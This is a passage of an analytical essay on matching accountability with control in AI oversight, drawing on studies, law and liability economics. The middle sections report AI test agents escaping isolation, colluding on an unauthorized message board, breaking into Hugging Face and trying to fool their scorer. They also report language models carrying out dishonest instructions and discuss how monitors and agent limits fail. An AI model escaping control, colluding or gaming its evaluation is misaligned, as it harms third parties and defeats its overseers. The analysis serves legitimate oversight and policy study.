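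Not every failure produces a crumple zone. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses, and lawsuits targeted the manufacturer instead of the technicians. Elish notes that the public learned of these accidents only after months of inquiries had traced the fault. She expects crumple zones to form mainly right after a highly publicized accident, when people look for an explanation before investigators have one.

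### Rules that require human oversight

Legislation can put a whole class of workers in the same position as Uber's operator. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Under such a rule, a court could use software to predict whether a defendant is safe to release before trial, as long as a judge makes the final decision.

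Green objects that most research finds that people can't reliably do this kind of checking, which fits the experiments in which people missed wrong AI advice. He also argues that the rules can themselves cause harm. Officials feel safe adopting a flawed algorithm because a human will review its output, and when it causes harm, the agency and the vendor can shift accountability onto the lower-level staff who had the final say. An agency that expects to shift accountability this way has less reason to test the algorithm before buying it.

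A survey of policy documents can show what the rules require, but not how often staff are blamed or whether agencies buy worse software as a result. Green's remedy would still reduce the mismatch between control and accountability. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing, provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, and get approval after a public review. Senior officials would then be accountable for the choice of algorithm, which they control.

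### Strain on the people who answer

Accountability without control can also hurt the person who bears it. In two 2006 studies by Hall and others, people who felt more accountable at work reported more tension and emotional exhaustion and less job satisfaction (summarized in Hall, Frink and Buckley, *An accountability account*, 2015). Autonomy, or having a say over one's own work, neutralized these effects.

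Supervising an AI system is a little like answering for a colleague's conduct. Zellars, Hochwarter and colleagues (2011), in *Accountability for others, perceived resources, and well being*, studied accountability for other people in two samples of 201 and 182 people. People who felt short of resources became more tense and less satisfied as they became more answerable for others. Those with plenty of resources were least tense when this accountability was moderate.

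These findings fit the reading of alignment as a match between control and accountability, but the studies measured how employees felt, not how many mistakes they made. Autonomy at work is also broader than control over a machine. A radiologist might set her own hours and choose her own cases, yet have no way to question the diagnostic tool's results. Some other studies have found that accountable employees are more satisfied with their jobs, so accountability is not always unpleasant.

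### Supervising a drone with fewer choices

If a supervisor often chooses badly, software could protect the public by blocking her worst options. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) investigated how this affects her sense of responsibility. In the study, 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten 40-second flights. Thirty seconds into each flight, the drone ran into a problem, such as bad weather. Ten seconds later, the screen showed six possible actions, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

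A simulated AI aid let some participants select any of the six actions. For others, it blocked all but four, two or one. In the first nine flights, the aid never blocked the right action. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that every participant would experience at least one crash. Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

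People who could select only one action felt less responsible than people in each of the other groups. They also felt that they had understood less and had done less to cause the crash. None of these feelings differed significantly among people with two, four or six actions.

Decisions followed the same pattern. In the first nine flights, people with one selectable action did better than the other three groups, which did about equally well. Surprisingly, people with two options did no better than those with six, even though random choices would be right half the time with two options and much less often with six. Perhaps the aid mostly removed actions that people would have avoided anyway.

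The results fit poorly with a simple version of the theory, in which people with more control feel more responsible and therefore prevent more harm. The group with the least control and the weakest sense of responsibility made the best decisions. Restricting the supervisor to two or four choices preserved her sense of responsibility but did not measurably improve safety. The restriction that did improve safety also removed the reason for having a supervisor.

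However, the gain followed from the experiment's design. The aid was always right, so a participant with one available action could go wrong only by rejecting it or running out of time. Real aids make mistakes. Suppose, to use invented figures, that people with a free choice pick a safe action 70% of the time. Limiting them to the aid's one action makes the drone safer if the aid is right 95% of the time, but more dangerous if it is right 60% of the time. Even with the better aid, the supervisor could not choose a safe alternative in the remaining 5% of emergencies. Because the aid in the experiment never erred, the results cannot show how many such errors she would correct if she kept a choice.

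The study also provides little evidence about whether feeling responsible makes people careful. Faas and colleagues asked about responsibility only after the final crash, nobody had to justify their decisions to a forum, and no real drone was at risk.

No action could have prevented the crash on the tenth flight, so people with six options had no more control over it than people with one, but they still felt more responsible. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer pseudo-choices, and this result suggests that the tactic could work well. A company could give its operators several useless buttons, and the operators might blame themselves when none of the buttons helped.

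People with one option felt less responsible, but all four groups rated the responsibility of the aid's developer similarly. The results for the AI system are less clear, because the study's abstract reports no change while its results section reports a difference between the groups with one and six options. According to Grote and colleagues' theory, accountability should move to the developer when control does. The participants did not make that adjustment on their own, so an employer or a regulator would probably have to make it.

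### Delegating dishonesty to a machine

People who control an outcome without answering for it may cause harm on purpose. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports a series of experiments on what happens when people can have a machine cheat for them. In the main task, participants earned more for reporting higher die rolls, so they could gain by lying.

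About 95% of people were honest when they reported the die rolls themselves. Among those who delegated the reporting to a machine and only set its goal, on a scale from maximum accuracy to maximum profit, just 12% to 16% chose full honesty. People cheated less if they had to spell out the machine's exact rule.

In other experiments, participants wrote instructions for either a human or a large language model. The language models were far more likely than the humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit prohibitions against cheating in the task reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. A manager who wants to cheat may therefore find it easier if she replaces an employee, who might refuse, with an AI agent.

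The experiments are only partial evidence about accountability. People who reported their own die rolls also faced no penalty for lying, and nearly all of them told the truth, so a lack of accountability was not enough to make most people cheat. The vague goal probably mattered because it let people profit from a lie without telling one themselves. If so, companies could require managers to give AI agents explicit rules and keep a record of them. Managers would find it harder to overlook what they were asking for, and auditors would have specific rules to question. The experiments support using explicit rules, but they did not compare managers who expected an audit with managers who did not.

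### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the providers that develop AI systems and the deployers that use them. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that this division does not match the causes of automation bias.

Article 14 of the act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to stay aware of automation bias. The provider controls some causes of this bias, mainly the design of the interface and the instructions, but the deployer controls others, including workload, training and the working environment. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't mention automation bias.

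Suppose a recruiter has forty seconds to check each application. The software provider can display a warning that people tend to trust its scores too much. Only her employer can give her more time, but no provision of the EU AI Act explicitly makes the employer responsible for how time pressure affects her judgement. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could plausibly read such a duty into Article 26. They also fear that providers will try to meet their own duty by just adding a notice. In a hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, a warning about errors made people check more but did not measurably improve their choices, so a notice alone may achieve little.

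The act may also encourage providers to make users trust AI too little. It mentions the danger of trusting AI too much but not the opposite danger, so a provider could protect itself by designing software that prompts recruiters to overrule its recommendations often. If a recruiter rejected good recommendations as a result, the employer and the applicants would bear the harm.

The duty would be hard to enforce in any case. One bad decision rarely proves automation bias, since the recruiter might have made the same mistake without the software. Experts could look for signs such as a long run of approvals a few seconds apart, but people sometimes disagree about what the right decision was. If the software selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview, women's selection rate is 75% of men's. A provider that had set its fairness threshold at 80% would consider this unfair, while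 an employer might look at the individual applicants and disagree.

### Doctors who stay liable

A less visible mismatch occurs in medicine when a doctor keeps the formal power to decide but software increasingly influences her decisions. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* (Madeira, Águas and colleagues, 2026) describes this mismatch in European psychiatry, where a risk score may influence whether a hospital admits, detains or discharges a patient.

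Suppose a patient says his suicidal thoughts are getting worse, but the software rates his risk as low. If the psychiatrist discharges him and he comes to harm, she may have to explain why she trusted the software over her patient. If she goes against the rating and harm follows, she may have to explain why she disregarded a tool her hospital had presented as validated. The developer chose the training data and the hospital chose the tool, but she signs the decision.

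This can affect patients before any lawsuit. Madeira and colleagues cite a survey of 254 Italian psychiatrists, most of whom reported practising defensively under legal pressure. A psychiatrist who worries about blame might detain someone who would have been safe at home. The survey did not concern AI, and Italian psychiatrists can be held responsible for some of their patients' behaviour, so the results may not apply elsewhere. Madeira and colleagues acknowledge that direct evidence on automation bias in psychiatry is limited.

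Madeira and colleagues propose dividing accountability among developers, hospitals and clinicians according to who controls a risk and who could have prevented the harm. The developer would be accountable for testing the tool and stating its limits, the hospital for checking that it works on local patients and for training staff, and the psychiatrist for judging whether the result fits the patient. In high-stakes cases, the psychiatrist would record her reasons whether she followed the software or overrode it, so that agreeing with it would no longer be easier to defend. Recording reasons would also take time away from patients, and they want researchers to measure that burden along with any benefit.

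## Developers and managers inside AI companies

Proposals to hold developers accountable for more of the harm from AI assume that developers can prevent it and will try to once they are accountable. Developers have several ways to control systems they cannot fully predict, but each has gaps. Whether developers use these methods depends heavily on what their company rewards and on who is responsible for handling each risk.

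### How developers regain control

*The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 35 IBM developers who had tried to reduce the risks of the AI agents they were building. The interviews show what the usual methods can do and where they fail.

Freezing a model ensures that people use the same version that developers tested. It prevents new faults from further training and lets developers investigate a failure without the model changing in the meantime. But the old faults remain, and a frozen agent may still choose different tools or plans in similar situations. Eight of the 35 developers worried that they could not reproduce what their agents did, and one explained that it is hard for a team to fix an output it cannot reproduce.

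A simpler method is to restrict the agent, which makes it less capable but more predictable. One developer had replaced a keyword search with an agent that wrote its own database queries, which made the product more adaptable but its results harder to repeat. That developer's agent now follows a predefined workflow. Fifteen of the 35 restricted their agents in similar ways, for example by fixing the format of the answers. When a fixed workflow is wrong, it tends to be wrong in the same way each time, so testers are more likely to find the mistake. However, it cannot handle cases its designers did not foresee.

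The IBM developers set an operating envelope by restricting which tools and data an agent could use, stopping agents that ran too long, and requiring a user's approval for risky steps. Such limits can block a harmful action even when nobody understands why the agent attempted it. They are most reliable when separate software enforces them, but developers typically wrote their rules as instructions to the agent. One complained that these were "not really constraints" because the agent could break them. The limits also don't prevent harm from actions they allow, such as a wrong answer to a permitted question.

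Testing reveals failures in situations that resemble the tests. Ten developers struggled to assess their agents' risks at all. One, whose agent did legal and compliance work, said there was "almost no way to say that this is correct". Another pointed out that unexpected things happen in live use.

Monitoring can catch problems that testing missed, but it limits the damage only if someone can step in quickly enough. Fourteen developers had added automatic checks on their agents' work, often using a second AI model. Seventeen worried that their controls were inconsistent, partly because many controls relied on the same kind of model as the agent, and one described such a check as "another point of failure".

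Developers can combine these methods so that one catches what another misses. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent gets past its limits in 1 run out of 100, and a monitor misses 1 in 10 of those cases. If the two failures are unrelated, 1 run in 1,000 goes wrong unnoticed. A company that runs 20,000 agents once each should still expect about 20 such cases. The failures may also be related, since the monitor may not be designed to recognize an unusual way past the limits. And if agents can share what they find, hundreds of others can quickly get past their limits in the same way.

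### What developers have reason to do

Most of these methods cost money or make the product less useful. In the IBM interviews, 22 developers mentioned the engineering work that safeguards require, 12 mentioned worse performance, and 10 said that reducing risk competed with business priorities. The developers paid most attention to risks that threatened the product, such as poor results or the loss of users' trust, and less to wider effects such as lost jobs.

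Fifteen developers described risks that seemed to be someone else's job. One called regulatory concerns "not really my concern". Another's experience shows a mismatch between control and accountability inside a single company. This developer depended on a tool with a security flaw, built by a different IBM team. Fixing the flaw was not a priority for that team, so the developer's own team had to work around it.

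Accountability motivated some of the developers. Eleven ranked risks partly by the legal or financial consequences of breaking rules such as the EU AI Act. The people Lee and colleagues chose to interview already had experience reducing risks and worked at a company with an AI ethics board, so developers elsewhere may be less motivated. We also cannot tell from the interviews whether the developers who worried about regulators built safer agents.

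Companies may hold few people accountable for harm to the public. Miller's *Simultaneous pursuit of accountability for regulatory compliance, financial benefits, and societal impacts* analysed 164 survey responses from Americans who had worked on at least three AI projects. About 95% said fairness was important to their organization. But when they listed what they had been accountable for on a project, only 12% included its social impact and 19% regulatory compliance, compared with 55% for product quality and 64% for making the system transparent and understandable.

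One person may have answered for social impact on behalf of a whole team, so these figures do not show that nobody did so on the other projects. The comparison between types of system is a bigger problem for the theory, which predicts that developers will answer for more of a system's outcomes as its autonomy increases. In the survey, 53% of those working on autonomous systems were accountable for financial benefits, compared with 31% of those working on other systems. Accountability for regulatory compliance was about the same in both groups, and the small difference for social impact could be due to chance.

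People in different jobs also have different ideas of what reducing risk involves. Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer (2025), in *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI*, surveyed 414 people in 43 countries, most of them in AI development. Managers tended to write guidelines and lead risk assessments, developers examined outputs and training data, and testers looked for problems affecting vulnerable groups. Security and privacy staff mostly kept to encryption and access control. This division of labour works if every risk is somebody's job, but nobody may be responsible for a new kind of failure. Baldwin and colleagues also cite a review of 38 papers in which many practitioners were unsure who was responsible for ethical failures, and developers passed accountability to users or senior management.

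Companies could try rewarding developers for raising problems. *Exploring the Impact of Rewards on Developers' Proactive AI Accountability Behavior* (Nguyen, Lins and colleagues, 2024) proposes that rewards make developers feel capable and free to choose, so they come to enjoy documenting and explaining their decisions before anyone asks, and keep doing it. It proposes that threats of punishment have the opposite effect. One reward it suggests is a bounty for finding flaws such as bias.

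A planned experiment with AI developers had no results to report. Even if punishment makes the work less enjoyable, fear of it might still make developers more careful. Paying developers bounties for finding flaws in their own systems could backfire, because they would earn more by leaving flaws to find. Bounties seem better suited to outsiders or other teams.

For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts on AI risk rated 24 kinds of risk over three rounds. They considered developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies most responsible for reducing the risks, and users and other affected people most vulnerable to them. For 18 of the 24, they saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years if current trends continue. They counted either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of over $100 billion as a catastrophe.

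The experts' view fits the theory's rule that developers are accountable for highly autonomous systems. But the experts judged who ought to reduce the risks, not whether holding those actors accountable reduces them.

### OpenAI's July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate how the agents behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, each meant to work in isolation, had communicated on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Judging by the reasoning they wrote down, their main aim was to learn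 how the test's automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice the problem. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

| 2026 | What staff knew | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the outage in July did not know about the board |
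| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a test whose agents were using the board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | An internal service failed, and responders found that it had been compromised | OpenAI rebuilt the service, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Staff did not know that agents were breaking into Hugging Face | The tests continued |
| 19–21 July | Another security alert led staff to the agents | OpenAI began stopping the tests, informed Hugging Face and went public |

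Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

Several groups at OpenAI could have made the incident less likely. The people who prepared the test had included many tasks that might be impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the people who trained the models had sometimes rewarded them for getting results by unintended means, which may have reinforced the habit.

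Others decided which safeguards to use. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run them on these tests. It had removed some other safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. That reason applies to safeguards that change a model's behaviour, but hardly to a monitor that only alerts staff.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This probably overstates what the monitors available in July would have done, because OpenAI expanded the system afterwards. Such monitors also depend on models writing down what they plan to do, and alerts help only if staff act on them. On 27 June, staff received an alert, traced it to the agents and let the test continue.

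Control at OpenAI was divided. One team had seen the agents communicating in May, on-call staff advised on whether to stop the test in June, and the leaders in charge in July did not know what the board meant. OpenAI observed that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and it plans to specify which teams must respond and who may stop or restart a test.

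After the most severe alerts, OpenAI now also expects on-call staff to pause the activity involved unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Someone who needlessly stops a costly test can point to the rule, so stopping becomes easier to defend than carrying on. It is harder to predict whether staff will follow the rule when a major project is running late.

It is less clear that a lack of accountability caused the incident. OpenAI had a reputation to protect, and it has since paused training on its latest models at what it calls significant cost. People at the company may not have expected to answer for harm from an internal test, but the published accounts do not establish this. Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed within weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

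### Who OpenAI answered to

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leaders, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security. Both reviewed the response to the incident. The board committee is more independent than the advisory group, but it still belongs to the organization it oversees.

The METR and Redwood investigators were outsiders and took no payment. They spent six days at OpenAI, questioned staff and read over a thousand records of what the agents had done. Their remit covered the agents' behaviour, but not OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they wrote that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

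In Bovens's terms, the investigators could question OpenAI and judge part of the answer, but they could not impose consequences beyond bad publicity. State officials have more power. According to CyberScoop, 15 state attorneys general wrote to demand more details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. California later sued the company.

### Dissent and dismissals

A forum outside the company often depends on employees to learn what to ask about. Employees may also see a danger before their managers do, as the team at OpenAI did in May. But they may not feel able to act on it. Baldwin and colleagues cite a study of software developers in which a quarter of participants from marginalized groups did not feel empowered to intervene over ethical problems.

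In October 2026, a dispute broke out over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said that they had committed a "breach of trust", that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers deny wrongdoing. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Korbak said talking to METR was his job and that he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with it. Balesni was working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

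The three fired researchers set out their case in a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, including the board committee, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). They warned that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak".

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company has good reasons to control what information leaves it, and it may share less with evaluators if it cannot trust its own staff. But cautious employees who do not know what they may tell an evaluator will probably say too little, even if these dismissals were justified. Written rules agreed with the evaluator in advance would help both sides. Laws that protect whistleblowers could also help, though they would not settle every dispute about confidential information.

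### Making executives personally accountable

Grote and colleagues want senior managers to answer for highly autonomous systems when developers lack the means to control them. This requires knowing which manager is in charge. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and assigned areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that everyone leading this work reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. OpenAI had not previously named Jain, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

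Since 2016, British banks have had to tell regulators in advance which senior manager is responsible for what. When a bank breaks a rule, regulators can penalize the manager responsible for that area if she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. This comes close to matching accountability with control, because regulators judge her by what she could have done. The effect on risk-taking is hard to measure, however. The rules reached all British banks at about the same time, so there is no obvious group of banks to compare them with, and regulators were also making banks safer in other ways.

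*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) provides a better comparison from New England banks between 1867 and 1880. New laws had protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only in marriages that began after the change. Bankers who had married earlier therefore had more to lose if their banks got into trouble. Banks whose managers had married after the change borrowed more relative to their capital, broke lending rules more often, and lost more capital and deposits in the depression of the 1870s. The effect was strongest among bankers with relatively wealthy wives, which suggests that the property at stake mattered and not just the bankers' age.

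This is some of the clearest evidence that people who already control a risk take less of it when they personally bear more of the loss. It supports the product reading of alignment, since the bankers all had a lot of control and differed only in the consequences they faced. But the bankers ran small institutions and knew lending well. An AI executive may not understand the danger in a model whose behavior her own engineers cannot predict, and she may expect to gain far more from a successful release than she could lose in a fine.

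A rule like Britain's would have made one named OpenAI executive accountable in advance for the safety of internal tests. After the break-in, a regulator could have asked her why the monitors were off and why the warning from May had not reached the people handling the outage in July. That prospect would have given her a reason to ask those questions herself beforehand. She would also have needed the authority to delay a test that other executives wanted to run, because otherwise the rule would only have given the company a more senior person to blame.

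## Legal liability and its limits for catastrophic harm

Someone harmed by an AI system can sometimes sue the company behind it without knowing which manager made the mistake. A simple economic model shows how the prospect of paying for harm makes a company careful, and why that prospect does little to prevent harm the company could never pay for.

### Why paying for harm encourages care

Suppose a firm sells an AI agent that could cause an accident. The victims' losses would be h. The firm spends x on care, such as testing and monitoring, and the chance of an accident, p(x), falls as it spends more. Under strict liability, the firm must pay for any accident it causes, however careful it was. If it wants the lowest average cost, it chooses x to minimize

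x + p(x)h

If a firm pays for all the harm it causes, its costs equal the total cost of care and accidents to society, so what is cheapest for the firm is also cheapest for society. The firm keeps spending on care until one more dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm.

As an invented example, let h be $10 billion and p(x) be 1/(10 + x), with x in millions of dollars. If the firm spends nothing on care, the chance of an accident is 10%. The firm's expected cost, in millions, is x + 10,000/(10 + x), which is lowest when 10 + x is the square root of 10,000, or 100. So the firm spends $90 million, and the chance of an accident falls to 1%.

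Now suppose the firm's assets, w, are only $400 million. It cannot lose more than it has, so it minimizes x + p(x)w instead. The minimum is now where 10 + x equals the square root of 400, or 20, so the firm spends $10 million. The chance of an accident is then 5%, and expected harm rises from $100 million to $500 million.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, generalized this effect. A firm is judgment-proof if it cannot pay all the damages a court orders. Under strict liability, such a firm takes less care the fewer assets it has, and below some level it takes none. It also takes on too many risky projects. The firm with $400 million expects to pay $10 million for care and $20 million for accidents, so it will sell the product if it earns more than $30 million from it, even though the product costs society $190 million with the best possible care.

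Shavell assumes that spending on care doesn't reduce the firm's assets. But it does, so a firm that expects an accident to bankrupt it may regard testing as slightly cheaper than it is, because the victims would have taken that money after an accident anyway. The difference is small when accidents are rare, about one cent per dollar spent if the chance of an accident is 1%.

### Negligence and strict liability

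Under a negligence rule, the firm pays damages only if it took less care than the law requires. Suppose courts require the firm to spend $90 million on care, the amount that is best for society.

| What the firm can pay | Care under strict liability | Chance of accident | Care under negligence | Chance of accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $90 million | 1% | $90 million | 1% |
| $3.6 billion | $50 million | 1.7% | $90 million | 1% |
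| $400 million | $10 million | 5% | $10 million | 5% |
| $100 million | None | 10% | None | 10% |

The firm with $3.6 billion takes more care under negligence than under strict liability. Its cheapest option under strict liability costs $110 million, including expected payments to victims, whereas under negligence it can spend $90 million on care and owe nothing after an accident. Firms with less than $2.5 billion find it cheaper to ignore the standard and risk bankruptcy, so the choice of rule makes no difference for them.

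Negligence has drawbacks too. A firm that meets the standard of care does not pay for the accidents that still happen, so it would sell a product that earns it $150 million but costs society $190 million. Courts also have to decide how much care is enough, which nobody has settled for new AI models. If a court set the standard at $40 million, a firm would have no legal reason to spend more. Strict liability leaves that decision to the firm, which usually knows its own system better than a judge does.

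### When users can also take precautions

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its bills and could lose $1 million if the agent pays a fraudster. The developer has tested the agent properly, and the chance of such a loss is 5% a year. Checking large payments would cost the company $10,000 a year and cut the chance to 2%, saving an average of $30,000 a year. Under strict liability with full compensation, the developer would reimburse the company whether or not it checked, so the company has no financial reason to check. Courts can restore that incentive by reducing compensation for careless users. Under negligence, a careful developer owes nothing, so the company would bear the loss itself and have reason to check.

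When money cannot fully make up for the harm, as with a serious injury, liability can lead to more expensive precautions than necessary. D'Antoni and Tabbach (2013), in *Inadequate Compensation and Multiple Equilibria*, studied accidents that either side could prevent. For example, an accident might do $100,000 of harm to a user, of which the developer would have to pay only $60,000. The developer could prevent the accident for $10,000 and the user for $30,000. If the user expects the developer to act, she does nothing and the developer pays for the precaution. But if the developer expects her to protect herself, it does nothing, and she spends $30,000 to avoid an uncompensated loss of $40,000. Both outcomes are stable, although the second costs three times as much. D'Antoni and Tabbach found that punitive damages, which are payments beyond compensation, make the more expensive outcome less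 likely but do not rule it out.

Often the victim is a third party, such as a patient, and both the hospital and the software firm could have prevented the harm. Courts then have to ask what each could realistically have done to prevent it. Doctors often fail to notice wrong AI advice, so making the hospital liable for every error its doctors overlook could shift the cost from the firm to the hospital without preventing many errors.

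### Evidence from medicine

Between 2003 and 2005, five American states capped malpractice compensation for pain and suffering and similar losses. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, compared hospitals in those states with hospitals elsewhere and found that patient safety generally got worse after the caps. This is some of the best evidence that liability prevents harm. But it may not apply to new AI models, because hospitals see many injuries every year and understand most of their causes, while developers of new models do not.

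Liability can also make doctors order care that patients don't need. Active-duty members of the US armed forces could not sue over negligent care in military hospitals, while their families could. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used this difference and found suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits lowered spending on hospital stays by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. The two studies looked at different hospitals and outcomes, so both may be right, and liability may prevent some injuries while also leading doctors to order some useless tests.

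Greater liability can discourage or encourage innovation. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) examines what happened when companies that supplied polymers for medical implants suddenly faced a much greater risk of lawsuits. New patents for implants fell sharply, while patents for polymers did not change significantly. Developers of general-purpose AI models might react as the polymer suppliers did and refuse to serve hospitals if medicine brought them little revenue and a lot of legal risk. In an earlier study, however, the same economists found fewer patents for medical devices in states that limited doctors' liability, perhaps because doctors who worry less about lawsuits have less use for safer equipment.

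Evidence about AI companies is still anecdotal. Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, faced lawsuits from families who blamed it for teenagers' suicides and other harm. CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) reports that the company then added pop-ups about mental health resources and stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations. But senators were also investigating the company, and the deaths drew a lot of publicity, so the lawsuits may not have been the main reason for these changes.

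### The case for no-fault compensation

*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021) describes a junior doctor who follows her department's guideline and consults an AI system about a patient with chest pain. She believes the system is more accurate than the average cardiologist. It gives a 76% chance of one condition, so she treats the patient for it. The patient has a different condition, for which that treatment is dangerous.

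If a doctor follows an AI system's wrong advice and a patient is harmed, she is negligent under the usual rules if an emergency specialist would have decided correctly, even though her hospital told her to trust the system. The patient may not know whether to sue the hospital or the developer, and the developer may be unable to explain the error. Under a no-fault scheme, the patient would receive compensation without having to prove that anyone did wrong. Supporters also expect staff to report mistakes more readily under such a scheme.

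New Zealand has had such a scheme since 1974. Patients cannot sue for damages, but they can claim for a treatment injury that was not a necessary part or ordinary consequence of their care. Officials collect the evidence, and patients can appeal. From 1992 patients had to show medical error, until the government dropped that requirement in 2005. The 2005 reforms gave more patients access to compensation but raised the cost.

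Critics argue that no-fault schemes weaken deterrence, and the results from states with damage caps suggest this is a real danger. Charging hospitals and AI developers a levy that rises with the injuries linked to their systems could give them a reason to prevent harm without requiring proof of fault in each case. Someone would still have to work out which injuries the AI system had caused.

### AI liability law in late 2026

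The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The directive treats AI developers as manufacturers. A person injured by an AI product must show that it was defective and caused the injury, but not that the developer was careless. Courts may presume a defect when the technology makes one too hard to prove. Manufacturers also remain liable for defects that their own software updates introduce after the sale.

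Two gaps remain. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. The directive applies to products on the market, so it probably does not cover a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it.

A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier for victims to prove that someone's fault had led to harm from an AI system. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament now want new liability rules, and that one of the Greens wants them to cover development and testing. A leading centre-right member replied that the EU AI Act is enough.

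In the United States, courts are applying older laws to AI, and few cases have produced final rulings. Character.AI agreed to settle five cases in 2026, so no court decided whether it was liable. Some courts have refused to extend Section 230 to chatbots, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026). That law protects websites from liability for what users post. Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had already sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

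Some of these disputes depend on what a developer could have known. A woman is suing OpenAI in Florida over a mass shooting that she says ChatGPT encouraged. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI argues it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. If courts accept such arguments readily, developers may have less reason to look for signs of danger, because what they don't notice cannot be used against them. A court can avoid this by asking what a careful developer would have noticed.

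### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. Bonta alleges that the company knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He also alleges in the complaint that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

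No court has ruled on these allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit seems to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The state is relying on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, so it does not have to show that anyone suffered a large loss. That matters because the damage was small compared with what similar agents might do. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

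California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation, and any profits from the violations, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If a court found that each of the two defendants committed one violation in each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court could count many more violations, but orders to surrender profits and change how OpenAI tests its models would probably influence the company more than the penalties.

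### When nobody can pay

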